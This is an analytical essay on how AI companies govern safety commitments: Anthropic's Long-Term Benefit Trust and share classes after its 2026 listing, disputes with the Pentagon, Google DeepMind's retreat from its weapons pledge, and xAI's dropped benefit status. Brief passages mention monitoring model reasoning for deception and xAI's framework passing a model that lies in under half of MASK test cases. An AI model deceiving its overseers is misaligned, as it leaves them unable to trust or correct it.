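Anthropic's managers chose to delay the company's next model in November 2026, but they could have chosen otherwise. If a chief executive wanted to release a dangerous model, someone else would need the power to stop them. Anthropic's founders planned for this in the company's 2021 investment documents, which provided for a committee with a say over the board. By 2023 the committee had become the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who choose some of Anthropic's directors and have no stake in its profits.

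### How the trust works

An ordinary trust holds property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, so it serves an aim instead of particular people. Its aim, like Anthropic's, is to balance profit against the responsible development of AI and the interests of those the company affects. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by three lawyers who helped design the trust, explains how the trustees are meant to pursue this aim.

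The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which is worth almost nothing but lets the trustees elect and remove directors. At first they could elect one of the five directors. That number was to grow over time and as Anthropic raised more money, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* promised them a majority within four years. By 2026 they had the right to fill four of seven seats.

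There are five trustees. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have elected their own successors after consulting the chief executive and the directors. They serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. They can ask the company for any information they reasonably need, but it can refuse in order to protect customers' secrets or avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

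Anthropic must also warn the trustees before it takes certain major steps. These include handing over a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026). *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions. That seems too strong, since Anthropic describes only a right to notice. Once warned, the trustees would have to get their directors to act.

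Only Anthropic and groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough can sue to enforce the trustees' duties. The public can't, although the trust exists for its benefit. The trustees are therefore more likely to be sued for sacrificing too much profit than for tolerating too much danger.

Under the 2023 design, the trustees could change the trust with the agreement of the shareholders or, until the trust gained its majority on the board, the directors. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could also change it without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority was to rise over time. Anthropic called this power a "failsafe" for an experimental structure. Fortune (2026) called it a "kill switch" in June. Anthropic kept the trust agreement private until October 2026, when it filed it with its prospectus.

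The trustees did not always use their power to appoint a majority of the board. One of their four directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and by 7 October they had not replaced him, loops reports. That left the trust with three of the six directors, one short of a majority. If the board had split evenly, the company's charter would have let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break the tie.

### What the listing changed

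Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, but 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
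| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The founders' share of the votes far exceeds their share of the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares make up about 5 per cent of the company. Each founder therefore owns roughly 1.4 per cent, and all seven together own about 10 per cent. Before the listing, when there were fewer shares, The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Amodei's stake at about 2 per cent.

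Before the listing, holders of preferred stock, the kind venture investors usually buy, elected one director, and ordinary shareholders elected two. Shareholders now fill all three seats in the general vote, so the founders can choose all three directors. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A stock that they would generally be unable to affect any vote, "regardless of how they vote".

If most of the founders can't agree on how to use the founders' share, its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders, so a serious quarrel would let investors decide. The share disappears once fewer than three founders have belonged to the founders' company for 90 days. The directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Staggered terms would slow any takeover of the board.

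The listing also changed who can overrule the trust. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can overrule it together. *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026) had reported that employees' special stock would break ties on some corporate questions. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under the filed contracts, employees lose this stock if they join a rival.

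Employees may protect a safety mission better than investors, because many of them joined for it. But they also own shares, and at OpenAI in 2023 nearly all the staff threatened to resign in support of the chief executive, against a board that had the formal power to dismiss him. Anthropic's employees could do something similar by voting, without threatening to resign.

### Who could stop a risky release

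If Anthropic's testers found a serious danger in a finished model and the chief executive wanted to release it anyway, the trustees couldn't forbid the release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic expressly denies them authority over daily management and strategy.

The board could order the chief executive to wait, or replace him. It has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, both appointed by the trust. But it isn't clear that managers have to bring a release to the board. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he didn't think he had seen any "explicit mandate" for this. At OpenAI, by contrast, the foundation's safety committee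 has a written power to halt a release.

If the question did reach the board, the founders' three directors would probably support the chief executive. All four of the trust's directors would then have to vote against the release to stop it, even though the evidence might be uncertain. If one of them disagreed or had resigned, the release could go ahead.

The trustees could respond by removing a director who had voted for the release and appointing someone more cautious, but the model might be on sale by then. They would also have to know about the danger, and much of what they know comes from the company. Their power is therefore better suited to correcting a pattern of careless decisions than to stopping one release. If they did confront the company, the founders could ask employees to help them overrule the trust.

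The situation is very different when the chief executive is the cautious one. Investors who disliked November's delay could sell their shares but could not outvote him. The structure protects careful founders from impatient shareholders, but it does much less to protect the public from founders who have become less careful. Those founders would also choose their own successors on the board for as long as their share lasted.

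Because the trust alone elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and excuses it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, KSL reports. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the trustees must give the committee advance notice of new trustees. This gives Amodei, a founder, the chance to argue against a candidate who might later oppose her, though the notice doesn't give her a veto.

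### The trustees in 2023 and 2026

The first five trustees were Paul Christiano, who had founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center; Jason Matheny, who ran RAND; Kanika Bahl and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who headed the global health charities Evidence Action and the Clinton Health Access Initiative; and Zach Robinson, interim head of Effective Ventures US. Effective Ventures US is part of the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do the most good and has come to treat AI as one of the world's most neglected dangers.

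Of the earlier trustees, only Shah, the chair, remained at the time of the listing. The others were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, during the 2008 financial crisis; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment in July, and Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs joined in October. The fifth seat was empty.

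In its prospectus, Anthropic lists AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise, but none of these four came from AI safety research. Christiano, who did come from that field, now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not a safety body.

Trustees mostly choose directors, and Bernanke, a former central banker, may be good at that. He has also had to make decisions in a crisis, with poor information and powerful people demanding a particular answer. But to judge whether a director was right to accept a risk, trustees must understand the technical evidence or rely on someone who does. They can ask Anthropic for resources, so they could probably hire advisers. Appointing an alignment researcher to the empty seat would be simpler and would cost the company nothing.

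### Growth, and suppliers who own shares

Seven people founded Anthropic in 2021, and by November 2026 it had more than 5,000 employees. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone. Revenue grew 45 per cent from the second quarter to the third, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing by Anthropic's standards.

Reported totals for the money raised in the listing differ because they include different things. As Zinner explains, the public bought about $81 billion of shares and seven companies bought another $26 billion privately, for a total of about $107 billion. The banks then used an option to buy extra shares, which raised the total to nearly $120 billion. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees and the roughly $2 billion that went to existing shareholders who were selling.

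Google and the chip company AMD had already promised Anthropic some of this money as conditional financing, and $12.5 billion of their purchases counted towards those promises. Anthropic got that $12.5 billion sooner and without the conditions, but can't draw it again later.

Estimates of Anthropic's spending commitments also vary. In October, Mowshowitz put its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Zinner gives a more recent figure of about $900 billion, based on the final prospectus. It covers all contractual commitments, though nearly all of them are for computing and infrastructure. A third figure, $269 billion, covers only the contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

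At its third-quarter rate of sales, Anthropic would take more than 13 years to bring in enough to cover its $900 billion of bills, but most of them are not due for years. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing, according to Mowshowitz, so with the proceeds of the listing it could pay that amount three times over without any sales revenue.

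Anthropic therefore isn't short of cash, and by the theory of resource dependence a single investor should have little power over it. Chips are a different matter. Five of the seven private buyers already supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Amazon and Google together own 28 per cent of the company. (The contracts that Rijo describes cap Amazon's stake at 12 per cent, which doesn't fit the 14.6 per cent in the final prospectus unless the two count shares differently.)

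These suppliers' shares carry no general votes, but their contracts give them other kinds of influence. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to Anthropic's revenue. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of rent for chips. The debt carries 9 per cent interest, or 13 per cent if it is issued during a breach of the agreement. Zinner points out that none of this shows that a supplier has ever put pressure on Anthropic.

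Such contracts could make caution more expensive even if no supplier complained. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion a year, or about $8 billion every six weeks, whether or not its next model is ready. A delay in training costs it less than the full amount, because customers keep paying for existing models and the company can use some of the idle chips to serve them. But waiting would be easier if Anthropic had rented less capacity. Because it orders computing well before it needs it, the decisions its managers make today also affect how much a pause would cost under their successors.

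### What Anthropic told investors about the danger

A prospectus has to warn buyers about anything that might seriously reduce the value of their shares. Anthropic's mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which is unusual wording for a prospectus. The company also reminds buyers on the cover that it is a public benefit corporation. A shareholder who later objected to an expensive safety measure would find it hard to claim they hadn't been warned.

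Mowshowitz criticised the rest for mentioning existential risk only briefly, treating control of models as an ordinary engineering problem, and playing down how much Anthropic would give up for safety. He also took it to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow down unless the whole industry does.

Anthropic's conduct soon afterwards was a little better than that, because the November delay did not depend on any agreement with competitors. The prospectus may understate what Anthropic's leaders are willing to do, since companies have a reason to sound ordinary when they sell shares. It is better evidence of their plans. They expect to use AI to develop better AI, and they told investors that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. A promise to slow that process would conflict with the business itself, not just with the release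 date of one product.

### The Pentagon dispute

The best evidence against erosion at Anthropic is its dispute with the Pentagon over military use of Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions. When Anthropic would not drop its demand, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, which can lose it military contractors as customers as well as the military itself.

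The disputed contract was fairly small. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's quarterly figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first three months of 2026, so the full contract was worth about four days' revenue. The designation threatened much more revenue, because companies that sell to the Pentagon might stop using Claude as a precaution.

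Courts have disagreed about whether the designations were lawful. On 27 August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation, which the Pentagon had issued under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

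After losing in court, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear its case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). It filed its prospectus 13 days later. Anthropic continued the case even though a company about to sell shares has a strong reason to settle a dispute with its government, and it could probably have done so by dropping the two limits.

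OpenAI took the business in late February 2026, when Sam Altman announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified network. He said that the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. If those terms match what Anthropic asked for, the company lost a great deal over conditions that a rival obtained by negotiating. It seems more likely that they leave the Pentagon more room for interpretation, since it had rejected any restrictions shortly before. In that case, Anthropic refused a compromise that OpenAI was willing to make. Which is true depends on how the contract works in practice.

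Either way, this sacrifice shows that in 2026 Anthropic would still lose money to keep a commitment. It is harder to explain away than delaying a product. It may have helped Anthropic keep and recruit staff, but managers could not have counted on that to make up for the loss.

It tells us less about the danger that most worried the founders. Refusing a customer's request limits how people use an existing model, but it doesn't require Anthropic to train its next model more slowly or let a competitor get ahead. A company could hold firm on the army's use of Claude and still give in, year after year, to pressure to build Claude's successors faster.

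### Coxon's resignation and the changing staff

Some of Anthropic's researchers think the company has given way on safety. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). On the day of Anthropic's stock market listing, he spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters.

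Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI largely because they thought its leaders didn't take safety seriously enough, and they hired mostly people who shared that concern. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), three former employees and two other people familiar with the company say it has sometimes struggled to keep its safety culture as it grew. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

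A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision and was trying to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful company can succeed commercially.

Five mostly anonymous accounts can't establish how 5,000 people think, and former employees are more likely than current ones to be unhappy. But growth made some dilution almost unavoidable. Even if all of the first 500 employees had joined because of safety, they would now make up at most a tenth of the staff. Later recruits may care just as much about safety, though.

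Employees who stayed at Anthropic can still speak openly about the danger of AI, which employees at OpenAI could not always do. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, though he judged current models to be low-risk. He and Coxon seem to disagree more about whether a careful company should be building AI than about how dangerous it is.

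The protesters Coxon addressed wanted a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. Anthropic has told its shareholders that its business depends on AI improving AI, so it could hire more safety researchers, fill the empty seat on its trust and publish longer risk reports without coming closer to meeting that demand.

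## Google DeepMind and xAI inside larger companies

Anthropic's founders kept a majority of the general vote when the company sold shares to the public. DeepMind's founders instead sold their whole London AI laboratory to Google in 2014 and tried to keep control of its most dangerous work by contract. Elon Musk set up xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation, but the company gave up that status about a year later. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026.

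### What DeepMind's founders asked for

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI. They were in a strong position when Google came to buy it because they didn't need to sell. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* reports that they had plenty of cash and planned to fund their research by designing games. Google paid about $600 million and accepted two safety conditions. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026), a summary of an interview with Hassabis's biographer, says that DeepMind's technology would have no weapons applications and that an independent committee would oversee the deployment of any AGI.

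A contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement gave the committee, known as the Ethics Board, control of DeepMind's core AGI technology if DeepMind ever created it. One of Hodson's sources said the contract gave DeepMind solid legal backing, and another said all three founders sat on the board. The companies never named the members, and no decision by the board has become public.

The board's control of AGI meant little until someone decided that AGI had arrived. AI models improve with each version, so Google could sell better ones for years without anyone having to declare one AGI. The agreement may define the term precisely enough to prevent this, but its text isn't public.

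DeepMind's health division was an early test of how well the company would keep its promises. Suleyman, who ran the division, wrote in 2016 that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". He also appointed a panel of outsiders to review the division's work. One member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017 because he thought the panel was window-dressing. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, disagreed, saying members could speak openly because they had no duty of confidentiality.

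In November 2018 Google announced that its new health division would absorb DeepMind's, and the partner hospitals got three days' notice. DeepMind said that no contract would move without the hospital's consent, so it may have technically kept Suleyman's promise. The panel's members could object to the takeover but not block it, because they lacked the powers of company directors.

### The end of the independence talks

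By then DeepMind depended on its owner for almost all its money. In 2017 it charged other companies in Alphabet, Google's parent, £54 million for its services and still lost £282 million. A laboratory with a single funder scores 1 on the concentration index, the highest possible. DeepMind had some power of its own, because many of its researchers were more loyal to Hassabis than to Google and could have found work at Facebook or Apple.

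DeepMind's managers negotiated with Google for more independence. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by nonprofits, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). Google called off the talks in April 2021. Instead, an ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives would review DeepMind's work, so DeepMind could overrule Google only if Google executives agreed.

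Internal review can still be useful. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* credits a DeepMind review committee with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Google also announced an outside council in 2019, but dissolved it little more than a week later, when staff protested against some of its members.

Hassabis later said that he had been wrong to want a "trustless" arrangement, one that would work even if Google acted in bad faith. He argued that a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to ...", and thought he could do more by earning the trust of Google's managers and taking part in their decisions. Turner (2026), a research scientist who resigned over Google's military work, quotes these remarks in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. Turner replies that an executive involved in those decisions faces the same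 crunch as a board, but with less transparency and worse incentives, including shares and friendships with colleagues.

OpenAI's history supports Hassabis's doubts about boards, since its directors had the formal power to dismiss Altman and lost control within five days of doing so. But Hassabis reached this view only after Google had refused the alternative. It is unclear from his remarks whether he learned from experience or stopped wanting what he couldn't get, which Emerson calls cost reduction.

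ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made DeepMind much more important to Google's business. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined Google DeepMind. Some months after ChatGPT came out, Hassabis said "This is wartime", according to a *Book review* of Mallaby's biography. The people who had promised to develop AGI carefully now also had to defend Google's main products against OpenAI.

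### Google's promise on weapons

In 2018 Google's staff protested against a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published a set of AI Principles, which listed four kinds of application it would not pursue:

- weapons
- surveillance that violated international norms
- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- uses that contravened international law and human rights

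Later that year Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI principles. It also lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so it might have lost anyway.

*Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) reports that the list was still on Google's website on 30 January 2025. Google removed it five days later, in an update that Hassabis helped to announce. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reports the company's explanation that "democracies should lead in AI development". In an interview that Turner quotes, Hassabis said that the world had become much more dangerous and that Google needed to work with governments. He also maintained that "Nothing's changed about our principles", because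 they had always required the benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

Google's old list ruled out weapons whatever the benefits. Now that the company weighs benefits against harms, it can approve a weapon if it thinks the benefits are large enough. *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) points out that the human rights commitment became weaker too. Google used to rule out technologies whose purpose contravened human rights, and now promises due diligence to align with them.

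Hassabis's point about a more dangerous world is a better argument, since a democracy under threat may need AI to defend itself and a rule written in 2018 could be too broad. But Google removed the whole list. If new threats were the reason, one would expect it to have kept the parts they didn't affect, such as a ban on weapons that choose their targets without human control.

The timing also fits other explanations better. Russia had invaded Ukraine three years earlier. OpenAI had dropped its own ban on military use in January 2024, so Google was competing with a company that could take such work. AFP's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended President Trump's inauguration. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who left Google in 2023, speculated that the company feared the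 new administration would treat it badly, though he said he had no inside information.

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for classified work and for "any lawful government purpose", according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). According to press reports quoted by Turner, the contract says that nobody should use the system for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful operations and requires Google to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Google said it was proud to support national security alongside other leading AI companies, in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

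In 2018 Google gave up Pentagon work after its staff objected, and in 2026 it accepted broader work although more than 600 employees had asked Pichai to refuse. Google has clearly abandoned its promise, but it is harder to tell whether its leaders care less about the issue, because refusing had become riskier. In 2018 Google risked losing only the contracts. By April 2026 the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk for insisting on limits, so Google might have signed even if its leaders were just as reluctant as before.

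The deal also affects the risk of losing control of AI. Google DeepMind's safety framework discusses reading a model's written reasoning for signs of deception. Turner argues that Google won't be able to do this on a classified network it can't see into, and that the military won't by default have trained staff doing it.

### A late safety report and a change of leader

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and xAI were among the companies that promised governments that they would be open about how they managed severe risks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in March 2025, and published a short safety report about three weeks later. Google said the model was still experimental and the documentation would follow, but it had already opened the model to users of its free service. That August, sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking the Seoul promise.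 Until the report came out, the public was using the model while nobody outside Google could check the test results, though the delay doesn't show that Google skipped any tests.

In August 2026 Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chair. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, answers directly to Pichai, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*. Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026) reports that the change followed model delays and several prominent departures. Jeff Dean, the only Google executive who had publicly backed Anthropic against the Pentagon, left in the same reshuffle to start an AI venture, according to Free Press Journal's *With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum*.

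Kavukcuoglu had spent 13 years at DeepMind and may care about safety as much as Hassabis does. But Hassabis had chosen to rely on personal trust instead of a binding agreement that a successor would have inherited, so a successor may have to earn that trust again.

### xAI's discarded legal form

xAI's founding documents committed it to having a "material positive impact" on society and the environment. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* explains that Nevada law required an outsider to assess its compliance every year, and xAI to publish a report.

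xAI ended this status in May 2024 without announcing it, while Musk was in a legal dispute with OpenAI over its own mission. The change became widely known only in 2025, when CNBC reported it from state records, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. A summary of CNBC's story on Dailymotion adds that xAI had never published the expected reports, and that Musk's lawyer was still calling it a public benefit corporation in court filings in May 2025.

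If even the owner's lawyer didn't know whether the company had this duty, the duty can't have influenced many decisions, so losing the status probably changed little inside xAI. The secrecy is more worrying, because for about a year outsiders could think that xAI had a legal duty to the public when it no longer did.

The duty wasn't specifically about dangerous AI. In 2023, Musk said a "maximally curious" AI would be safe because it would find humanity interesting. That is a theory about how to design an AI, and it didn't commit xAI to giving anything up. xAI may never have had much of a safety mission to erode.

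xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, a day after an earlier version of Grok had posted antisemitic messages on Musk's social network, X. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the omission, and xAI published a report about six weeks after the launch. It had also promised a final safety framework by May, but published it only in August.

The framework allowed xAI to release a model if it was dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on a test called MASK. MASK checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the answers it gives when it has no reason to lie. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found vaguer phrases, such as "as appropriate", in most companies' frameworks. A numerical limit is better because outsiders can check it, but this one would still pass a model that lied in 49 cases out of 100.

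Musk already ran both xAI and SpaceX when they merged, so xAI kept the same boss. But xAI is now one part of a company whose main business is rockets and satellites, which makes xAI's conduct harder to judge separately. Some of xAI's duties, however, no longer depend on the legal form Musk chooses. As Stelling and colleagues explain, California now requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it.

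### What a parent's money protects

Google's wealth protected DeepMind for several years. DeepMind could lose £282 million in 2017 without seeking investors or selling a product to the public, while OpenAI had to set up a new company in 2019 to attract capital. But Google could leave DeepMind alone only while its work mattered little to the rest of the business. Once chatbots threatened Google's search engine, Google needed DeepMind's models in its products, and as the owner it could insist on having them. Google had plenty of cash in 2023, so this pressure came from competitors and not from a shortage of money.

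A parent company's other businesses also expose an AI lab to outside pressure. DeepMind alone would have had little to fear from the American government, but Google sells the government cloud services and was fighting antitrust cases the government had brought. Turner warned colleagues that such pressures would make Google give in to the Pentagon. SpaceX launches satellites for the military, so refusing a request about AI could put rocket contracts at risk. In 2026 a Pentagon official listed Google and SpaceX among the companies that supported the armed services "for all lawful use cases".

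OpenAI has no parent company and also agreed to supply the Pentagon, so independence from a parent doesn't guarantee a different result. Lévesque (2026) argues more broadly in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all resolve conflicts in favour of financial interest, whatever their legal structure. Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use is a strong counterexample.

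The terms DeepMind negotiated and its founder's influence seem to have delayed Google more than they stopped it. Google spent years in talks before rejecting DeepMind's independence, and it had to delete its weapons pledge publicly, while Musk could end xAI's legal duty with a filing that few people noticed. But by 2026 both laboratories' models were available to the Pentagon on similar terms.

### Sacrifices by Google and xAI

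Google was cautious about releasing chatbots before ChatGPT came out. According to TBPN Digest, Hassabis admitted that the public minded made-up answers much less than Google had assumed. By waiting, Google lost its chance to be first. The mistake was expensive, but Google didn't know how expensive it would be when it made the choice. A chatbot that answered questions directly might also have reduced Google's income from search advertising, so the company may have had a financial reason to be cautious too.

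Google's withdrawal from a Pentagon drone contest in February 2026 is better evidence. The contest offered $100 million in prizes for technology to control swarms of drones by voice, and Google's entry had advanced. Google left after an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026), though its official reason was a lack of "resourcing". BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* reports that xAI and OpenAI had also advanced.

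So Google's reviewers could still stop a weapons project a year after the company had deleted its list. Google gave up little, though, because Alphabet takes in $100 million in a little over two hours. Turner also points out that reviewers can only object to uses they know about. The classified contract doesn't require the Pentagon to tell Google how it uses the models.

xAI's founder, Elon Musk, backed a California bill in August 2024 that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. Musk was apparently willing to accept some constraint on xAI, although the bill would have bound its competitors too. In January 2026 xAI restricted Grok's ability to make sexualised images of real people, but by then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and regulators elsewhere were investigating.

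xAI is not known to have delayed a model because its own testers found a danger. Perhaps it never has, or perhaps it has done so without telling anyone. Google DeepMind's models did run late in 2026, but it isn't clear whether safety testing contributed. If it did, Google made a sacrifice without taking credit for it, and Kavukcuoglu will have noticed that Hassabis gave up the daily running of the laboratory soon afterwards.

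## How well the theories fit the AI companies

Of the three older theories, resource dependence best explains why the AI companies retreated from their promises, and professionalisation explains it worst. The table gives the fact each rating is based on.

| Company | Cooptation | Resource dependence | Professionalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partly fits: Microsoft had no board seat in 2023 but helped to defeat the board | Fits: the board could not replace its staff, and Microsoft had offered them jobs | Partly fits: many safety specialists left, but two cofounders still run the company |
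| Anthropic | Unknown: suppliers own large stakes, but there is no public case of one changing a safety decision | Partly fits: once its listing had made it rich, it delayed a model but did not restore its promise to pause | Does not fit: its founders were in charge when it withdrew the promise |
| Google DeepMind | Partly fits: the health division's outside reviewers could object to Google's takeover but not block it | Fits: Google refused it independence while supplying almost all its money | Does not fit: its cofounder Demis Hassabis helped to announce the end of the weapons pledge |
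| xAI | Does not fit: there is no sign that any outside group had a say in its main decisions | Unknown: there is no public evidence that a funder wanted it to drop its benefit status | Does not fit: Elon Musk was in charge throughout |

According to the professionalisation theory, hired managers take over from the founders and then change the goals. This fits the AI companies poorly because the founders mostly changed the promises themselves. Hassabis did hand over the daily running of Google DeepMind in August 2026, but Google had dropped its weapons pledge 18 months earlier.

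Michels's theory that leaders come to put their organisation's survival first fits more closely, though these founders, unlike his leaders, hardly need the salary. OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that they must stay among the leading companies to make AI safe. Goal displacement often starts with an argument like this, because it gives leaders a reason to defend the company's position in every conflict. But the argument could also be right. The leaders' priorities would be tested if keeping that position clearly made AI more dangerous, because leaders who still put safety first would then give it up.

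Cooptation predicts that an organisation's leaders will give way first on matters they care little about, as TVA's leaders did. This did not happen at OpenAI, which refused computing power to Superalignment, a team working on a problem the company had called critical. In 2025 Microsoft also lost its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, which it presumably wanted to keep. Microsoft looks more like a supplier in a strong bargaining position than an ally that had taken over OpenAI's policy.

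Resource dependence explains who won these conflicts better than it explains when they happened. DeepMind had relied on Google's money for years before ChatGPT came out, but Google needed DeepMind's models for its main products only after that. The theory can explain Anthropic's first refusal to drop its limits on military use, because the contract was small, but not why Anthropic still refused once the Pentagon had put much more of its revenue at risk.

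### Amoral drift

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales designed their theory of amoral drift for companies with many small shareholders. Suppose a bidder offers each shareholder $10 more than a share is worth, and plans to recover the money by polluting a river. One shareholder would pay $1,000 to prevent the pollution. If there is a one-in-ten chance that their decision determines whether the bid succeeds, refusing is worth $100 to them, so they turn down the $10. If the chance is one in a million, refusing is worth a tenth of a cent, so they sell. Everyone else reasons the same way, so the bid succeeds even if every shareholder wants a clean river.

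According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, Hart and Zingales expect boards to give up their commitments even when no one bids for the company, because directors believe they have a legal duty to maximise share value. A founder who wants to prevent this can write the commitment into the company's charter, issue shares with unequal voting rights, or set up a board like that of a charitable foundation.

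This version of the theory explains little of what happened at the four companies. None of them is known to have faced a hostile bid when it weakened a promise. Protecting a company's leaders from shareholders also preserves a commitment only if those leaders want to keep it. OpenAI already had a board like a charity's, and Musk controlled xAI, which still gave up its legal duty to the public within about a year.

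Anthropic's listing will provide a better test of whether the threat of a takeover makes companies shed their commitments. Its founders hold a majority of the general vote, so a bidder can't outvote them there. If Anthropic now sheds its commitments as quickly as listed companies without such protection, the threat of a takeover can't be the reason.

### Staff and suppliers who own shares

The Harvard Law Review chapter extends the theory to companies whose ordinary shareholders are weak. It calls the employees and suppliers who push such companies towards profit "superstakeholders", because they own valuable shares and the company can't do without them. The argument has four premises:

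1. AI start-ups can't afford to pay scarce researchers and suppliers entirely in cash, so they pay them partly in shares.
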